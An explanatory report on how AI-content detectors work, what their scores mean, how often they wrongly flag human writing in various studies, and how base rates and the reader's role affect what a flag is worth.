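# Who Should See the Results of Unreliable AI-Content Detectors

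## What a detector reports and who may be shown it

AI-content detectors are programs that estimate whether a person or an AI system made a given text, image, video or recording. They look for patterns that AI-made work tends to share, so they don't need a record of how the work was made. Teachers use them to check student essays, online platforms to check uploads, and journalists to check footage. Anyone with a browser can paste in an article and get a result within seconds. Detectors flag some human work as AI-made and miss some AI work. The harm a mistake does depends largely on who reads the result and what that reader does next.

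*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) begins with an instructor checking an undergraduate's biology essay, which is logical and fluent but perhaps a little too orderly. The instructor pastes it into a detector, which reports "98% AI-generated", and Schnell asks what the 98% measures. The instructor could talk to the student, lower the grade or file a misconduct report. If the same text had appeared online as an opinion piece by a city councillor, other people could act on the same number. A platform's trust-and-safety analyst, whose job is to find fraud, fake accounts and other abuse, could investigate the account that posted it. A journalist could publish a story about the councillor or hold it back. A member of the public could post a screenshot of the result with the councillor's name on it.

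### From content to score to flag

A detector is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into classes. Its developers train it on large numbers of items known to be human-made or AI-made, using features that separate the two. For text, these features include word choice and sentence structure. Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, notes that they resemble the "tells" that sharp-eyed readers already point out to one another. Several early detectors also relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a sequence of words. AI-written text tends to have lower perplexity, but so does the prose of someone writing in a second language with a narrow vocabulary, or of a scientist using the set phrases of a discipline. Schnell points out that a real signal can have more than one cause.

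Images and video leave other traces. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes early detectors that picked up the marks of upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small image. Later detectors rebuild the picture with a generative model and measure how much the result differs from the original, since this difference tends to vary between AI-made pictures and camera pictures. Both cues depend on the generator and on what has happened to the file since, so a detector may recognise one image generator's output far better than AI images in general.

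The model gives each new item a score. Hive's *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground*, the documentation for a commercial detector, describes an image score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more confidence that AI made the image. An item is flagged when its score reaches a threshold, which Hive recommends setting at 0.9 for images. For video, Hive's system splits the file into frames and scores each one, and the company recommends flagging the video if any frame reaches 0.9. A single frame can therefore get a whole video flagged, and longer videos have more chances of being flagged, whether or not AI made them.

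If the operator raises a detector's threshold, it flags less human work but misses more AI work; lowering it has the opposite effect. Schnell shows that no threshold removes both kinds of mistake as long as some texts could have come from either source. The content doesn't determine the right threshold, so someone has to decide which mistake matters more. Often the vendor or the institution that bought the tool decides this well before any reader sees a flag.

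A false positive is a human-made item that the detector flags, and a false negative is an AI-made item that it fails to flag. Sensitivity is the share of AI-made items that the detector flags. The base rate is the share of AI-made items among all the items checked, so it depends on the classroom or platform, not on the detector. A flag from the same detector is less likely to be correct where AI-made work is rarer, and Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation.

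### What "98% AI" can mean

Most people will read the 98% on the instructor's screen as the probability that AI wrote the essay, and some companies intend it that way. In *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results*, GPTZero, which makes a widely used text detector, defines the percentage as its model's probability for the document and warns users not to read it as the share of the text that AI wrote. In the company's example, an article that a person wrote and ChatGPT then polished scores 4% AI, 39% human and 57% mixed. GPTZero also gives a confidence level for each result, from "highly confident", where it puts its error rate below 2%, down to low confidence, where the rate is 14% or more.

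Other companies report the percentage of the text that looks AI-made. Turnitin sells software that universities use to check student work, and its guide for instructors, *Using the AI Writing Report*, defines the percentage as the share of "qualifying text" that the model identifies as likely AI-made. Only sentences in the paragraphs of a longer piece qualify, which excludes tables, bullet points, poetry and code, so 98% on a lab report full of tables describes only its paragraphs. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) gives a similar definition. The detector divides a document into segments and scores each one, and 30% on a ten-page paper means that roughly three pages have patterns typical of a language model. Pangram's percentage also includes AI-assisted writing, which may come from a grammar tool or from a writer who used AI to translate a draft into English.

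The difference is clearer at 40% than at 98%. If the score is the share of the text written by AI, 40% can be a confident finding that AI wrote four pages out of ten, which would be a serious matter in many courses. If it is the probability that AI wrote the document, 40% means that AI more likely than not didn't write it. An instructor who switches between products that use different measures, but keeps interpreting the score the old way, will misread it without noticing.

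The percentage can also be a rescaled model output that is neither of these things. Reality Defender sells detectors for audio, images, video and text, and its *Understanding your Results* explains how it calculates the percentage for an image. Several models each look for a different kind of manipulation, such as a swapped face or the noise pattern of an image generator. The system weights their scores by relevance and combines them into one percentage. It then converts the result to a simpler scale, from "minimal" to "high", that covers both the amount of AI content and the likelihood of manipulation. The company cautions that a high level does not necessarily mean the entire file is fake. One model may score a file very low while another scores it very high, and a reader who sees only the combined figure cannot tell that they disagreed.

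Even customers of the same vendor can get different explanations of its score, depending on which document they read. *Is That Text AI or Not*, a guide by Gillham, the founder of the detection company Originality.ai, presents the score as the percentage of a text that is likely AI. *Human-Written Content Flagged as AI*, a company help page updated in July 2026, calls the score a confidence signal and lists reading it as a percentage of words among the mistakes to avoid. The guide covers version 5.0 and the help page names no version, so a change of product may explain some of the difference.

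Schnell adds a problem that better labelling would not fix. Calculating the probability that AI wrote an essay requires an assumption about how common AI-written essays were in the class to begin with, and the screen does not show which assumption was used. It is also unclear what "AI-written" covers. One student asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of a finished draft, while another takes an outline from it and writes every sentence alone. A third has the chatbot write the draft and then rebuilds each paragraph. A detector reduces each of these histories to a single label, following whatever rule its developers used to sort their training examples.

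Vendors already decide which parts of a result readers see. Turnitin found more false positives among low scores, so it replaces any figure from 1% to 19% with an asterisk and shows no highlights. In August 2026 it also merged the separate highlight colours for AI-generated text and AI text reworked by a paraphrasing tool, because instructors could read more certainty into the distinction than the signals supported.

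### Detectors and provenance checks

A detector infers origin from style or artifacts, while a provenance check looks for a mark attached when the content was made. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a verification tool that searches an uploaded image or audio file for two kinds of signal. One is a signed record in the file's metadata, following an open standard called C2PA, which can state which tool created the file and when. The other is SynthID, a Google watermark embedded invisibly in the pixels or inaudibly in the sound. Hive's detector would return a score for any photograph, whereas OpenAI's tool has a result to report only if it finds a signal from OpenAI.

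A check that finds no signal does not prove that a file was made without AI. OpenAI lists the reasons in its help pages: the file may predate the signals or come from a product that does not add them, an upload or format conversion may have stripped the metadata, and cropping, compression or editing may have damaged the watermark. The file may also come from another company's generator, which OpenAI's tool does not cover. Google's chatbot Gemini can also check for SynthID, but according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* it recognises only content from Google's own tools, even though other companies have adopted the same watermark. Gemini may therefore find no match in a ChatGPT image that does carry SynthID.

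A match is much stronger evidence of origin than a high score, but it does not establish whether a picture is accurate, who made it, or whether a caption describes it correctly. Signed records can also mislead. Adami points out that someone could photograph an AI-generated image with a camera that signs its pictures, and the new file would carry a valid record of having come from a camera.

A teacher who is suspicious of an essay like the biology one can rarely check its provenance, and usually has either a detector or no tool at all. OpenAI introduced provenance signals for images first, then audio, and didn't announce an expansion to text in the European Union until October 2026.

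### The readers and what they decide

Schnell lists four steps from a score to an accusation: the text resembles AI output, an AI system produced it, this person used AI, and this person broke a rule. No step follows from the one before without further evidence, and a detector can help only with the early ones. People who see a detector's result differ in how many of these steps their decisions require.

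A resemblance may be enough for an analyst to decide whether to open an investigation. Jia and colleagues likewise write that a score can be enough to prioritise review but far too weak for a public accusation. If the flag was false, the analyst closes the file and has lost only some time, provided that nobody suspended the account in the meantime. Misconduct investigators at universities are in a similar position. Since January 2026, Turnitin has shown AI scores in the reports that its customers' investigators use, partly to help them choose which submissions to examine first. But even analysts and investigators eventually need more than a score. Brinsmead's *Understanding Your Image Scan Results* describes a fraud analyst who sees "Manipulated" on the screen and must then explain the finding to a manager, a regulator or an auditor.

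Analysts also look at many texts at once. Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of Indicator, an outlet that covers digital deception, tested Pangram and told the Reuters Institute that it was probably "a pretty solid tool" at scale. Across thousands of articles, it can show roughly what proportion is AI-generated, even if some individual flags are wrong. But he was extremely worried about its use in individual cases, and the remaining readers are mostly judging individual cases.

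A journalist decides whether to publish a story or hold it. Jia and colleagues imagine a newsroom receiving a video that has passed through several accounts and platforms. Part of the scene was filmed, part was generated, and the soundtrack was replaced. The newsroom needs to know which parts are altered, where this version came from and what it can print based on the evidence. A detector's flag helps with the first question at most. It can justify a delay while reporters trace the footage, because a delay is much easier to reverse than a published claim that real footage is fake.

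A teacher decides what grade to give or whether to report a student, and reporting requires all of Schnell's steps. Turnitin tells instructors not to use its result as the sole basis for action against a student, and its *How should I review the AI Writing report?* describes the score as a single data point to consider alongside what the teacher knows of the student. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) describes a hypothetical professor who accuses a student because a detector reported "95% AI" and then cannot explain or defend the charge at a hearing. Creo and Ranganath built a detector that marks specific passages and gives reasons for each, so that the professor has something to check. Teachers have an advantage over the other readers because they can sit down with the writer and ask about the argument.

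Members of the public decide what to believe, what to share and whom to accuse. Adami reports that some people now post detector results on social media to name and shame writers, journalists and politicians. A reader can accuse someone within a minute of seeing a percentage, with no editor or hearing in between, and usually has no way to ask for the writer's drafts. Some writers have begun adding typos on purpose to make their work look human.

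The person whose work the detector scored is a fifth possible reader. This person already knows who wrote the essay but needs to see the score to respond to it, and has the notes, earlier drafts and version history that the other readers lack. The teacher often decides whether a student sees the result. Turnitin's guide for instructors describes a setting that lets students open the report themselves, including the percentage and the highlighted passages, but the company's *Why can't I see the AI writing detection report?* says that students cannot see these reports and that an instructor who wants to share one must download it and send it.

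## The false-positive rate

For someone who wrote a text without AI, the risk of a wrong flag depends on the false-positive rate, the share of human-made items that a detector flags. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define it as a conditional probability:

FPR(t) = Pr(score ≥ t | a person made the item)

Here t is the threshold and the vertical bar means "given that". The miss rate is the probability that an AI-made item scores below t, and sensitivity is one minus the miss rate. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90% would flag 10 of 1,000 human essays and 900 of 1,000 AI essays. The chance that a flagged essay came from AI depends on both of these rates and on the base rate.

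The formula doesn't specify which human-made items to test, and the choice can greatly change the result. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained a simple detector on the words used in Czech texts, mostly from newspapers and magazines. It flagged 1.0% of human texts it hadn't seen from the same collection. At the same setting, it flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A reported false-positive rate is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the detector, the threshold and the population of texts tested.

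A low false-positive rate is also of little use without the detector's sensitivity, because a detector that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh and found one that flagged 0.0% of the human passages and 0.0% of the AI-made ones.

### Thresholds and policy caps

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and two kinds of customer review. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage on the same topic and at a similar length. The researchers ran everything through three commercial detectors and an open-source baseline, a RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained on the output of its early model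 GPT-2. For each detector and genre, they chose the threshold with the largest gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate. These are the false-positive rates they found:

| Human-written text | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.25% | 53% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.13% | 69% |
| News articles | 460 | 0.08% | 1.00% | 0.26% | 78% |
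| Blog posts | 199 | 0.00% | 0.50% | 0.00% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.75% | 1.00% | 2.18% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.50% | 2.38% | 1.70% | 31% |
| Passages under 50 words, by genre | under 50 | 0–2.5% | 0–3.3% | rejected some passages | 29–49% |

On full-length passages, the commercial detectors also missed few AI-made texts. The highest miss rate in any genre was 2% for Pangram, 4.5% for Originality.ai and 7% for GPTZero. RoBERTa missed up to 51% and also flagged most human writing. The detectors differ so much that no single error rate is useful for "AI detectors" in general. A teacher who uses a free open-source tool may get nearly random results, even if a colleague's commercial detector is fairly accurate.

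The commercial figures are still best cases, because the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same passages they used to measure the errors. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and few users would know to change it between the two. The zeros also come from limited samples. A detector that flags none of 192 résumés could still have a true false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, a summary for general readers, reports that all three commercial tools had rates below 1%. That holds for the pooled corpus, which is half novels, but not for every kind of review.

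Jabarian and Imas also tried the same fixed thresholds on every detector. When they lowered Pangram's threshold from 0.9 to 0.1, its false-positive rate rose from zero to 0.1%, or two passages in the corpus, and its miss rate on GPT-4.1 text fell from 1.6% to 0.45%. The same change raised Originality.ai's false-positive rate from 0.11% to 0.27% and cut its miss rate on Claude Opus 4 text from 42% to 30%. GPTZero's false-positive rate stayed at 0.71%, about 14 passages, at every threshold. Its scores apparently cluster near 0 and 1, so any threshold in between classifies the passages in almost the same way.

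A threshold of 0.9 thus means something different in each product, which makes it a poor basis for a rule. Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions start from a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate they will accept. The institution adjusts each detector's threshold on a sample of relevant texts until the rate is under the cap, then compares how much AI-made text each detector misses. With a cap of 1%, Pangram missed at most 0.3%, GPTZero between 0.2% and 2.9%, and Originality.ai between 0.4% and 14%, depending on the model that wrote the text. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram still missed less than 0.4%, but Originality.ai missed up to 23% and GPTZero missed all of it. GPTZero's few false flags seem to score as high as its correct ones, so a threshold strict enough to remove the false flags also removes the correct ones.

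A cap on the false-positive rate makes an institution decide openly how many false accusations it will risk, but checking that a detector stays under the cap takes a lot of human writing. The strictest cap in the audit was 0.01%, or one text in 10,000. A corpus of 1,992 passages is too small to confirm that rate, since a single false flag would put it at 0.05%. A university with a large archive of old essays could check a cap of 0.5%, but a teacher with only 60 essays could not. Someone using a public website usually has to accept the vendor's threshold.

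### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

The audit used published texts and reviews, but most accusations concern essays. Isley, Gaebler and Goel studied 7,462 applications submitted from 2020 to 2025 to a master's programme in public policy in the United States (*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, 2026). Each application included at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, one day before that year's deadline, so the researchers counted every flag on an essay from 2020 to 2022 as false.

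GPTZero labels each essay "AI written", "mixed" or "human" and gives a confidence level. Pangram uses similar labels but gives no confidence level for the whole document. The false-positive rate depended heavily on which labels the researchers counted as AI. The ranges below cover the three years, and an applicant counts as flagged if at least one of their essays was flagged.

| What counts as AI | Essays flagged | Applicants flagged |
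|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The "AI" rows agree with the audit, although they cover a different kind of writing and newer versions of the detectors. Counting "mixed" as AI too multiplied the share of applicants wrongly flagged by about 18 to 31 for Pangram. For GPTZero, the looser rule, which also accepts any level of confidence, multiplied it by about 5 to 9. In a pool like that of 2022, an office that acted only on Pangram's "AI" label would wrongly suspect about 5 of 1,000 applicants, and one that also acted on "mixed" would wrongly suspect about 119. People who used no AI get the "mixed" label much more often than the "AI" label, so a teacher would be wrong to treat "mixed" as the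 safer finding because it sounds milder.

The applicant column is higher because each person has several chances to be flagged. If errors on five essays were independent, a rate of 2.8% per essay would lead to 13% of applicants being flagged at least once, close to the 11.9% the researchers observed. The imaginary detector with a 1% rate would flag about 5% of honest students at least once over five assignments.

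Applicants' rates were higher in 2022 than in the other two years under every rule. Some of those flags may be correct, since a few applicants could have used ChatGPT on the last day or an earlier language model before that. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its detector, but its competitor Pangram had slightly better results. The researchers removed page headers and copied essay questions before scoring, which changed the label of 1,015 essays across all six years, 865 of them from AI to not AI. The reported rates therefore may not apply when an instructor pastes in a whole document with the assignment printed at the top.

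### Writers in a second language

The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. According to Al Ali and colleagues, the detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of these essays, compared with 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Schnell reports that all seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and that only two of the 91 were not flagged by any detector.

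Liang and colleagues traced much of the difference to perplexity. The essays flagged by all seven detectors used more predictable language than the rest. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays then contained some AI writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes their reverse experiment, in which ChatGPT simplified the word choice of the American essays and the detectors flagged many more of them.

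Later work supports part of this account. Al Ali and colleagues measured the same English essays with a newer language model and again found the TOEFL essays more predictable. A detector that relies mainly on predictability should therefore still disadvantage non-native writers of English. In Czech, however, non-native writers' essays were less predictable than those of native pupils. Grammatical errors make a text less predictable, and in Czech, with its many word endings, they outweighed the effect of a limited vocabulary. The researchers tested three kinds of detector on Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers.

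The claim that detectors in general flag non-native writers of English has not held up either. Schnell cites a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school. These detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no disadvantage for non-native writers. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had submitted English test scores. Their result is more relevant to schools today because it concerns commercial detectors that schools can buy. But these applicants were applying to an English-language master's course and had weeks to revise, so the result may not extend to beginners writing under exam conditions, as the TOEFL candidates did.

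Comparing Chinese test-takers with American 13-year-olds also mixes up the effect of language with those of age, subject and task. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing each text with a revised version of itself. They obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, along with human-edited versions, from the editing company Wordvice. More than 100,000 of the manuscripts predated ChatGPT. On these older originals, 13 open detectors had false-positive rates ranging from 0.0% to 100.0%.

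The extreme rates reflect the threshold more than they reflect non-native writing. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5, without adjusting it to the texts. They had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers and tested no commercial detectors, so the study doesn't show how much worse non-native writers fare. Its comparison of original and edited manuscripts is more informative. After editing, the share of pre-ChatGPT manuscripts flagged by the detector Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while the share flagged by MAGE, another detector, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Paying a professional to correct their English may therefore make a researcher more or less likely to be flagged, depending on which detector the journal uses. One of the authors works for Wordvice, which has an interest in how detectors treat edited text.

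### A language the detectors were not trained on

Ozaman tested five popular public detectors, all trained on English, on Kazakh writing, which is further still from the training data. Turnitin, GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai do not list Kazakh among their supported languages, so an institution without a specialised tool may download a free one. The human passages came from encyclopedia entries, news, web pages and student essays written before ChatGPT. The worst detector, TMR, flagged 81.4% of them at its default threshold. Desklib flagged 79.6% of the student reports and essays. Fakespot flagged 25.5% of the passages at full length and 87.6% when Ozaman cut them to their first 50 words.

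A policy that caps the false-positive rate can't make these detectors useful. When Ozaman raised their thresholds to bring false positives down to about 1%, none caught more than 1.3% of the AI-made text. TMR tended to give human passages higher scores than AI ones, which no threshold can correct.

Detectors trained on Kazakh did much better, although their default thresholds were wrong too. One of Ozaman's own detectors flagged 7.6% of human passages and 24.4% of 50-word human excerpts. The AI texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones, so it had partly learned to treat short text as a sign of AI. Ozaman then reset the threshold using 391 human passages on topics the detector had not seen in training. False positives fell to 0.8% on full passages and 1.0% on short excerpts, and the detector still caught 98.8% of full-length text from familiar AI models. But it caught only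 47% of text from KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan, down from 86% before the change. The false-positive rate is still uncertain even with 391 passages, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 3.7%.

In a final check of 52 supposedly human passages from the benchmark, Ozaman judged only 33 valid, since others were broken off or read like machine translation. But TMR flagged 28 of the 33 valid passages, so poor data can't explain the worst results. The study tested no commercial detectors, so it can't confirm or refute the claim of a vendor that advertises Kazakh detection with false positives "reduced to 1%". It shows that such a claim needs evidence from Kazakh writing, and that a few hundred local texts can greatly improve a detector that has learned the language.

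### An essay polished by a chatbot

All these rates assume that somebody can sort the test texts into human and AI. An essay doesn't fit clearly into either group if a student writes it alone and then asks a chatbot to improve the sentences. If a detector flags the essay, the student will call it a false positive, because the ideas, the structure and most of the wording are their own. Under GPTZero's definition the flag may be correct, since its "AI written" category includes human text that AI has rewritten.

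A detector's error rates depend on how testers label AI-polished essays, so the same flags can make it look careful or useless. In Ozaman's test, the reset Kazakh detector flagged 0.8% of human passages and 7.7% of human passages polished by AI. Suppose 900 students write unaided and 100 have their essays polished. At those rates, the detector flags about 7 unaided essays and 8 polished ones. If polished essays count as human, the detector has 15 false positives among 1,000 essays, or 1.5%. If they count as AI, the false-positive rate is 0.8%, but the detector has missed 92 of 100 AI essays.

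Polishing can also lower a score, as it did for the TOEFL essays in 2023. A teacher therefore can't rely on a higher score to show whether a student used a chatbot to correct grammar.

By contrast, the same Kazakh detector flagged 82.5% of mixed texts in which an AI model had continued a passage after about 50 human-written words. A flag on such a text is right about most of the words but wrong about the opening, and Ozaman concludes that it is little evidence of how much a person wrote. Jabarian and Imas tested only texts written entirely by a person or generated by AI, so Pangram's near-zero rates do not cover either kind of mixed text. They suggest a strict cap in education, partly because it should leave light help from a grammar tool unflagged, though it would also miss more AI writing. That is sensible where a course permits such help. Where a course forbids it, the strict cap will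 miss most students who break the rule, and a looser one would falsely flag more students who followed it.

### Why some error remains

Better training removes many errors, but there is a limit that no detector can pass. Schnell explains it with two imaginary lotteries, one that draws texts written by people and one that draws texts written by AI. Let H(x) be the probability that the human lottery produces a particular text x, and A(x) the probability that the AI lottery does. The total variation distance adds up the differences between the two over all possible texts and halves the sum:

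TV = ½ Σ |H(x) − A(x)|

It is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. Suppose that human and AI texts are equally common and that a detector knows both lotteries perfectly. Its best strategy is to choose the more likely source for each text, and it makes a mistake whenever the less likely source actually produced it. Averaged over all texts, its error is

smallest average error = ½ (1 − TV)

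Suppose 2% of human writing and 2% of AI writing consist of the same texts in the same proportions, such as short standard answers to an exam question, and everything else differs. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.98, and the smallest possible average of the false-positive and miss rates is 1%. A detector can treat all the shared texts as human, which gives no false positives but misses 2% of the AI texts, or it can flag them all, which gives a false-positive rate of 2% and no misses. Better software can't lower the average error, because the words of a shared text don't show whether a person or an AI wrote it.

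The formula rules out a perfect detector but allows very good ones. A detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate can never exceed TV. The imaginary detector has a difference of 0.89, so it could exist only where TV is at least 0.89. In the audit, Pangram reached a difference above 0.99 on news articles, which suggests that professional news writing overlapped very little with the articles those four models produced. The total-variation result, which sceptics sometimes cite as proof that detection must fail, supports that conclusion only if TV is close to zero, and the measurements show that it often isn't.

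How much the distributions of human and AI text overlap depends on length and subject. Schnell notes that adding more text can't make the best possible detector worse, and the commercial detectors in the audit made more errors on short reviews than on novels. He also stresses that human text has no single distribution. It differs between a lawyer, a schoolchild and a scientist writing in a second language, and AI text differs by model and prompt. A small overlap for one pair of distributions doesn't guarantee a small overlap for another, so Pangram's result on news doesn't establish how it will perform on lab reports.

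### Workado's 98% claim

Vendors usually advertise accuracy, the share of all items that a detector classifies correctly. This figure combines false positives with misses and depends on which texts are tested. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, challenged Workado's claim that its "AI Content Detector" was 98.3% accurate. Workado sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday text, and said it was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia.

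According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the company's model for an undergraduate thesis and published it for anyone to use. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their test on academic text. On other kinds of text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-made items. Workado ran no tests of its own on the kind of text its customers submitted.

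The case depended on which texts the detector was tested on, as did the results for the Czech abstracts and the Kazakh essays. The 98.3% was a real measurement, but of the wrong texts. The FTC's April 2025 announcement gave 53% as the detector's accuracy and quoted an official who said that it "did no better than a coin toss", but in the complaint 53.2% is the sensitivity. If that figure and the 74.5% accuracy come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector flagged only about 4% of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half. The complaint doesn't state the false-positive rate, although it mentions a student wrongly accused of cheating as an example of the harm such tools can do.

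In August 2025 the FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well a detector works unless the claims are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the company must also describe this evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, and the order generally ends after 20 years. The order binds only Workado and sets no maximum error rate, so other vendors' figures still need checking one at a time. Some pass. For example, Isley and colleagues found GPTZero's results on the old admissions essays consistent with the company's stated error rate.

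### Images and video

The Workado order also covers image and video detectors, and the false-positive rate is defined the same way for them. It has to be measured separately from the text results above, because image detectors use different cues, which compression and resizing can weaken or imitate. A rate measured on original camera files may not hold for copies that have passed through several messaging apps, and journalists and platform analysts usually receive such copies. Old photographs could serve as examples known to be human-made, as the old essays did, but they come from older cameras and don't represent the pictures people take now.

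Edited pictures raise the same problem as polished essays. When a photographer uses AI to remove a lamp post from a photo of a real street, a flag is correct if the rule covers any AI editing, but a false positive if it covers only scenes that never took place.

For video, the false-positive rate depends on whether one counts frames or whole videos, since a single frame can get a whole video flagged under a rule like Hive's. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one real frame in 1,000. If the errors were independent, it would flag 9.5% of real videos in which it checked 100 frames. Neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to occur together and the true figure would be lower, but it would still exceed 0.1% unless the errors always hit every frame of a video at once. A vendor that quotes its error rate per frame is therefore likely to understate the risk for anyone who posts a long recording.

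## Base rates and what a flag means

Someone looking at a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. This likelihood is the detector's predictive value, the share of flagged items that are AI-made, and the false-positive rate alone doesn't determine it.

Schnell works this out in counts for a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones. If AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, the detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags (16%) are right. If AI wrote half of the essays, the same detector flags 4,750 of the 5,000 AI essays and 250 of the 5,000 human ones, so 95% of its flags are right. An instructor would see the same flag in either case.

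The general formula is Bayes' theorem applied to a flag. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate:

predictive value = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all items that are AI-made and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all items that are flagged, rightly or wrongly. The theorem is easier to use by hand with odds, which are the chance that AI made the item divided by the chance that a person did. A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

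odds after a flag = odds before the flag × s/f

For the imaginary detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, s/f is 90, so a flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-generated by 90. A flag from Schnell's detector multiplies them by 19. Raising the imaginary detector's sensitivity to 100% would only increase the multiplier to 100, whereas cutting its false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 900. Evasion lowers s, which makes the remaining flags weaker evidence.

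### One detector and four readers

The table applies the imaginary detector to 100,000 items in each of four settings. The base rates are illustrative.

| Reader and items checked | Base rate | AI-made items flagged | Human-made items flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged items that are AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst scanning a platform's uploads | 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 0.01% |
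| Member of the public checking news articles | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 0.1% |
| Teacher checking a class's essays | 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% | 1.1% |
| Journalist checking clips already under suspicion | 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 9.2% |

About eleven of the analyst's twelve flags are wrong, while the journalist's flags are almost always right. Clean results are less reliable for the journalist than for the analyst, as the last column shows. When the detector doesn't flag one of the journalist's clips, there is still about a one in eleven chance that AI made it, so the newsroom has more reason to distrust a clean result than a flag.

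The base rate also matters when a score is meant as a probability. Suppose the score in Schnell's example, "98% AI-generated", comes from a detector that the vendor calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts. The score then means odds of 49 to 1, based only on the text itself. The same text has an 84% chance of being AI-made in a class where AI wrote 10% of the essays, and a 33% chance where AI wrote 1%.

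### Estimates of real base rates

The largest estimates for coursework come from a detector. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) covers submissions from October 2025 to April 2026, including 33 million from American higher education. Of these, 19.4% had an AI score above 80%. The figure was 9.8% in British and 10.2% in Australian higher education, and 5% to 6% in the three countries' secondary schools. If these were the true base rates, the imaginary detector's flags would be correct about 83% of the time in a secondary school with a 5% base rate and 96% of the time in American higher education.

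The share of work flagged as AI can change fast. Turnitin flagged 3.3% of English-language submissions as at least 80% AI in mid-2023, and 14.8% between October 2025 and February 2026. Some of that increase may come from the software, since the company used its original detector for the first figure and its latest version for the second. Both figures count flagged work, so they include false flags and leave out AI writing that the detector missed.

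The base rate can depend even more on the definition of AI use than on the year. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, reports that 53.6% of Australian submissions in Turnitin's data contained some AI writing, over five times the share that scored above 80%. Survey results also depend on the definition. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, polled 1,054 British undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. They found that 12% had at some point put AI text directly into assessed work, 25% had put it in after editing it, and 94% had used AI to help with assessed work. Having AI explain a concept counts towards the 94%, but a detector is unlikely to notice it and many courses allow it. A base rate is useful in the formula only if it uses the same definition of "AI-made" as the detector's error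 rates.

Banning generative AI doesn't guarantee a low base rate of AI use. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants to their American master's programme in 2025 had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero confidently labelled as AI-written, although every applicant had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI.

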